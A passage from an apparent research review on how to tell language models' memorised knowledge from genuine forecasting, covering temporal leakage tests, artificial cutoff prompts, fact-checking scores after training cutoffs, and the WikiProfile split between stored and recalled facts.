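Testers could collect far more questions by using events from before the cutoff. They might tell a model to pretend it is 2010, ask how the economy will develop, and compare its answers with what happened. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue that such a test can't measure forecasting skill.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare the actual model with an imaginary one that the same training procedure would have produced from text up to 2010. The tester wants to know what the 2010 model would answer but can question only the actual one. The actual model may answer correctly because it recalled the outcome or because it worked out the answer from evidence available in 2010. A wrong answer may be a failed forecast or an imitation of what a forecaster of that time would have believed. Whatever the actual model answers, the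 2010 model could have given any answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that stricter instructions don't solve this problem. Further training to make the model forget doesn't solve it either, unless someone can examine what the training removed.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also measured how much economic data GPT-4o had stored. They asked a version with an October 2023 cutoff for monthly official figures, and quarterly ones for economic growth, from 1990 to February 2025. Its average error for the American unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for dates before the cutoff and 0.26 for later dates. For growth, the error rose from 0.15 to 0.95. They then checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of a threshold, such as 4 per cent unemployment. Across the four rates they tested, more than 96 per cent of answers did so for dates before the cutoff, compared with between 29 and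 53 per cent for later dates.

GPT-4o still gave realistic unemployment rates for dates after its cutoff, with an average error of 0.26 points. Unemployment usually changes slowly, so a model could get this close by repeating the last rate it had stored.

The period after the cutoff covers only 17 months, so the 29 and 53 per cent correspond to 5 and 9 correct answers. Seventeen months are enough to show that the near-perfect recall had stopped, but too few to measure forecasting skill. Someone tossing a coin would get between 5 and 12 right about 95 per cent of the time, and a forecaster with a true accuracy of 65 per cent would typically get 11, which is within that range. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object more generally to studies that report results for the past and then use a few recent months as a check, because so small a sample can't reveal even a large effect of memorisation.

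Telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 made no visible difference to its accuracy. It correctly judged whether growth would exceed 2.5 per cent in 97.6 per cent of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent of those afterwards. After its actual training cutoff, it was right in 40 per cent of quarters, apparently two out of five.

Hiding names and dates is not reliable either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening of a company's presentation to investors, with names, numbers, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The remaining text mentioned little more than production delays, a retail division and a change in tax law. GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised every such presentation by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

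None of this shows that models can't forecast. Researchers can test them on events after their training data ends, or train models on text that stops at a chosen date, as some have done. The experiments also can't show everything a model has stored. If GPT-4o fails to give a share price, a different prompt might still elicit it, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat any measurement of memorisation as a lower bound.

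### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often models use later facts after being told not to. They distinguish storing a later fact, which they call memorization, from using it despite the instruction, which they call temporal leakage. Because a model cannot leak a fact it has not stored, they first asked each question without restrictions and kept only the facts the model could produce.

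In one of their tests, the model must give the exact dates of about 300 unpredictable events, such as disasters, while assuming that the current date is a week, a month or a year before each event. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the true date even though the prompt explicitly prohibited the use of later information.

| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
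|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |

These models date from 2024, and the test has a flaw. The question is in the past tense, as if the event had happened, but the prompt says that it has not happened yet, so a model that gives the date may just be answering the question. In the published example, the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground on 13 January 2012, but the prompt sets the current date to 28 January, so the correct answer would not break the rule.

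Liu and colleagues also asked for share prices a year ahead and counted a prediction as leakage if it came within 3 per cent of the true price. An explicit instruction reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 86.56 to 7.15 per cent, but the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about 72 to 491 dollars. A well-informed forecaster at the time would hardly have made predictions that far from the analysts'. The instruction may have led the model to avoid the stored price, which is the ambiguity that Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe.

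Later knowledge is harder to suppress when it affects the answer indirectly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, gave models an artificial cutoff and two possible answers, only one of which fitted it. When a question asked directly about something that had changed after the cutoff, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5 per cent of the time. When a later event had only influenced the outcome, they switched about 19.2 per cent of the time. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff that dates the Tokyo Olympics to 2021 is using knowledge of the pandemic, although the question doesn't mention it.

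Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning stage. However, simply asking a model to think step by step can lower its success. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's success on a filtered set of the same questions fell from 56.7 to 28.6 per cent with this prompt. The written reasoning may have brought up events the model was supposed to ignore. Success rose to 74.0 per cent when the model first restated its cutoff and then listed relevant facts from before it.

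Asai and colleagues also chose 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly and asked it whether each had ever happened, with the cutoff set to the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The model gave the required "No" 72.0 per cent of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5 per cent with the improved one. Its remaining failures can't come from missing knowledge. Answering "No" about a war it knows of shows only that the model followed the instruction, because a model that had never read about the war might also make different predictions about other things.

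### A fact-checking score that rose after the cutoff

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy rose after the training cutoff, although it should fall if accuracy measured recall. The study asked five models to label 61,514 published claims as true or false, or to give no verdict, and checked the answers against professional fact-checkers' verdicts. GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021, correctly labelled 66.05 per cent of the earlier claims and 79.75 per cent of the later ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 72.57 and 80.45 per cent.

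Some of the later claims may concern older events. A politician speaking in 2023 can repeat a falsehood from 2015, and a model could then recall the correction. To check this, Saju and colleagues collected another 3,033 claims, published between August 2024 and February 2025, and had GPT-4o mark those that required knowledge from after the cutoff to check. GPT-3.5 judged 74.56 per cent of the marked claims correctly, and 75.14 per cent of the rest. If GPT-4o sorted the claims correctly, older content therefore explains little of the high score.

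Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may also have trained the models on newer text after the official cutoff. This is unlikely to explain the results for the additional claims, which are all more recent than the model versions they list for the main experiment (January 2024 for GPT-3.5 and May 2024 for GPT-4o).

The balance of true and false claims is a more likely explanation, though Saju and colleagues do not report it for each period. Suppose a model correctly labels 85 per cent of false claims but only 50 per cent of true ones. If 46 per cent of the claims are false, it scores 66 per cent. If 85 per cent are false, it scores 80 per cent without having learned anything new. These scores would match GPT-3.5's results almost exactly. The claims up to 2020 come from an existing dataset and the later ones from a different source, so comparing the periods largely means comparing two collections,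 and a change in the balance is plausible.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's odds of answering correctly rose by 9.8 per cent with each later year of publication, even in a regression that included the fact-checkers' verdict, the language and the type of claim. If the regression adjusted fully for the verdicts, their changing balance can't be the whole explanation. The regression apparently did not adjust for the source of the claims.

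The wording of a claim is another possible cue. GPT-3.5 was right about 77.11 per cent of claims phrased as opinions and 58.19 per cent of those phrased as facts. A larger share of opinions could not explain the whole increase, because that share would have had to grow by about 72 percentage points. But false claims may also have a recognisable tone, which would let a model judge them by tone without knowing anything about the event.

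Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the scores exclude claims on which the model gave no verdict. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 additional claims that required later knowledge, and those may have been easier to judge. A tester could resolve much of this uncertainty by scoring true and false claims separately and drawing the earlier and later claims from the same source. The existing figures do show that a model can be right about four out of five recent claims without having read about the events.

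### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* introduces a test called WikiProfile to find such facts. It has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club in Manchester.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. The model receives the article's text up to where the answer appears and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. This resembles training, where the model had to predict the same words after the same text. Four questions test recall without the article. Two of these ask where Oasis first played, and two ask in reverse which band first played at the Boardwalk. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

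The researchers put the questions to 13 models, eight times each, and had another model mark the replies. A question's grade g is the share of correct replies among those marked clearly right or wrong. The definitions are then:

- Stored: g > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the article.
- Known: g > 0.5 for all four questions without the article.

The models answered the storage questions without reasoning, because reasoning might let them infer facts they had not stored. They answered the recall questions both with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for four models. The last column covers the remaining facts, including a few that a model had apparently not stored but could infer.

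| Model | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Stored but not known | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall 38.4 per cent of the facts, though it had stored nearly nine tenths of these. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, had stored about 63 per cent of the facts it failed to recall. Larger models thus have fewer gaps in what they store, and a larger share of their failures comes from retrieval.

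GPT-5 often failed to recall facts it had stored, especially rare ones. It had stored 98.4 per cent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 90.7 per cent of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 77.8 per cent from the most-visited pages but only 52.9 per cent from the least-visited. Reversing the question also lowered recall of stored facts, from 83.0 per cent to 74.0 per cent.

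Rewording a question without changing its direction had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons. This supports PRISM's assumption that rewording should not prevent recall. However, WikiProfile has only two wordings for each question, and opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

Reasoning before answering helped mainly with stored facts. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had not recalled directly, compared with roughly 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. The researchers compare failing to recall a stored fact to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Because most of the facts need only one step, they think reasoning mainly helps a model find the answer and seldom helps it deduce the answer.

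The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs only one success to count as having stored a fact but four to count as knowing it. If a model had an independent 92 per cent chance of passing each of the four questions, it would pass all four only 72 per cent of the time. On questions in the original direction, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 86.9 per cent of the facts it had stored, so the gap for those questions is about half the gap shown in the table.

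The storage test may also count some guesses as stored facts. For example, an article that says a band is from Manchester narrows down where it might have played its first concert. The researchers removed facts that seemed easy to guess from the preceding text, but a model may use clues that they missed. Articles about events after the cutoff would be a useful control, since a model that passed the storage test on them must have guessed or inferred the answer. Until someone runs that control, 95 to 98 per cent is best treated as an upper estimate of what GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored. The figure also applies only to Wikipedia, which developers of language models use heavily.

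### What a wrong answer can show

Suppose Portugal won the 2022 Harbour Cup and a model answers "Spain". A model whose training data didn't include the result might well give the same answer. The error therefore shows that the model has learned to answer with a team, but it doesn't show whether the model has stored the result.

A tester can look for the missing fact by changing the prompt. The model might answer "Portugal" after reading the first half of an article about the final, when asked which tournament Portugal won in 2022, or when allowed to reason first. Any of these would suggest that the fact was stored, unless the prompt gave it away. If none of them works, the tester still can't tell whether the fact was stored, because another prompt might have succeeded. The 2026 final is a clearer case, since its date alone shows that the training text could not have contained the result.

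The prompt can also cause a wrong answer of the right category. Fouilhé and colleagues told 31 models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. Many repeated the false answer. Rewording the question alone changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer rather than the false one by as much as 95 percentage points. The researchers also asked their questions without the false statement to find out which facts the models could recall. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any of the 500 books tested, so their wrong answers about authors don't show that the prompt had overridden a stored fact.

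### Choosing between two answers

A model that can't produce an answer may still pick it from a list. On WikiProfile's reverse questions, GPT-5 produced the answer for 74.0 per cent of the facts it had stored and picked it from four options for 90.7 per cent. Guessing can't explain the difference, because even if the model guessed correctly a quarter of the time when it didn't recognise the answer, it must have recognised about 88 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model has stored the connection between the two names but has trouble using it in the reverse direction.

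A model that scores 60 per cent on 1,000 two-option questions is clearly above chance, which is 50 per cent, but the score has more than one explanation. The model may recall a fifth of the answers and guess the rest, or it may be slightly more likely to choose the right answer on every question. Asking each question many times can help to separate these cases. In the first case, the model should choose consistently on the questions whose answers it recalls, while in the second, its answers should vary on every question.

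The model may also answer correctly without any information about the particular case. In the four-team tournament used to explain the no-knowledge baseline, Spain wins half the time, France a quarter, and Portugal and Norway an eighth each. A tester offers the true winner of each final alongside one of the other three teams, chosen at random. A model that always picks the more frequent winner, and chooses at random between Portugal and Norway, will be right 71 per cent of the time, even on finals played after its cutoff. For the same reason, OLMo 2 may not be recalling facts when it beats chance on entities that occur only once in its training text.

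To rule out a fixed preference for certain teams, the tester can use each pair of teams in both roles. For every question in which Spain is the right answer and Norway the wrong one, there should be another with the answers reversed. A model that always picks Spain would then score exactly 50 per cent on these questions. A higher score on events before the cutoff would be evidence of partial knowledge, as long as the questions contain no other clues. To score higher on events after the cutoff, the model would need to have forecast some of the results.
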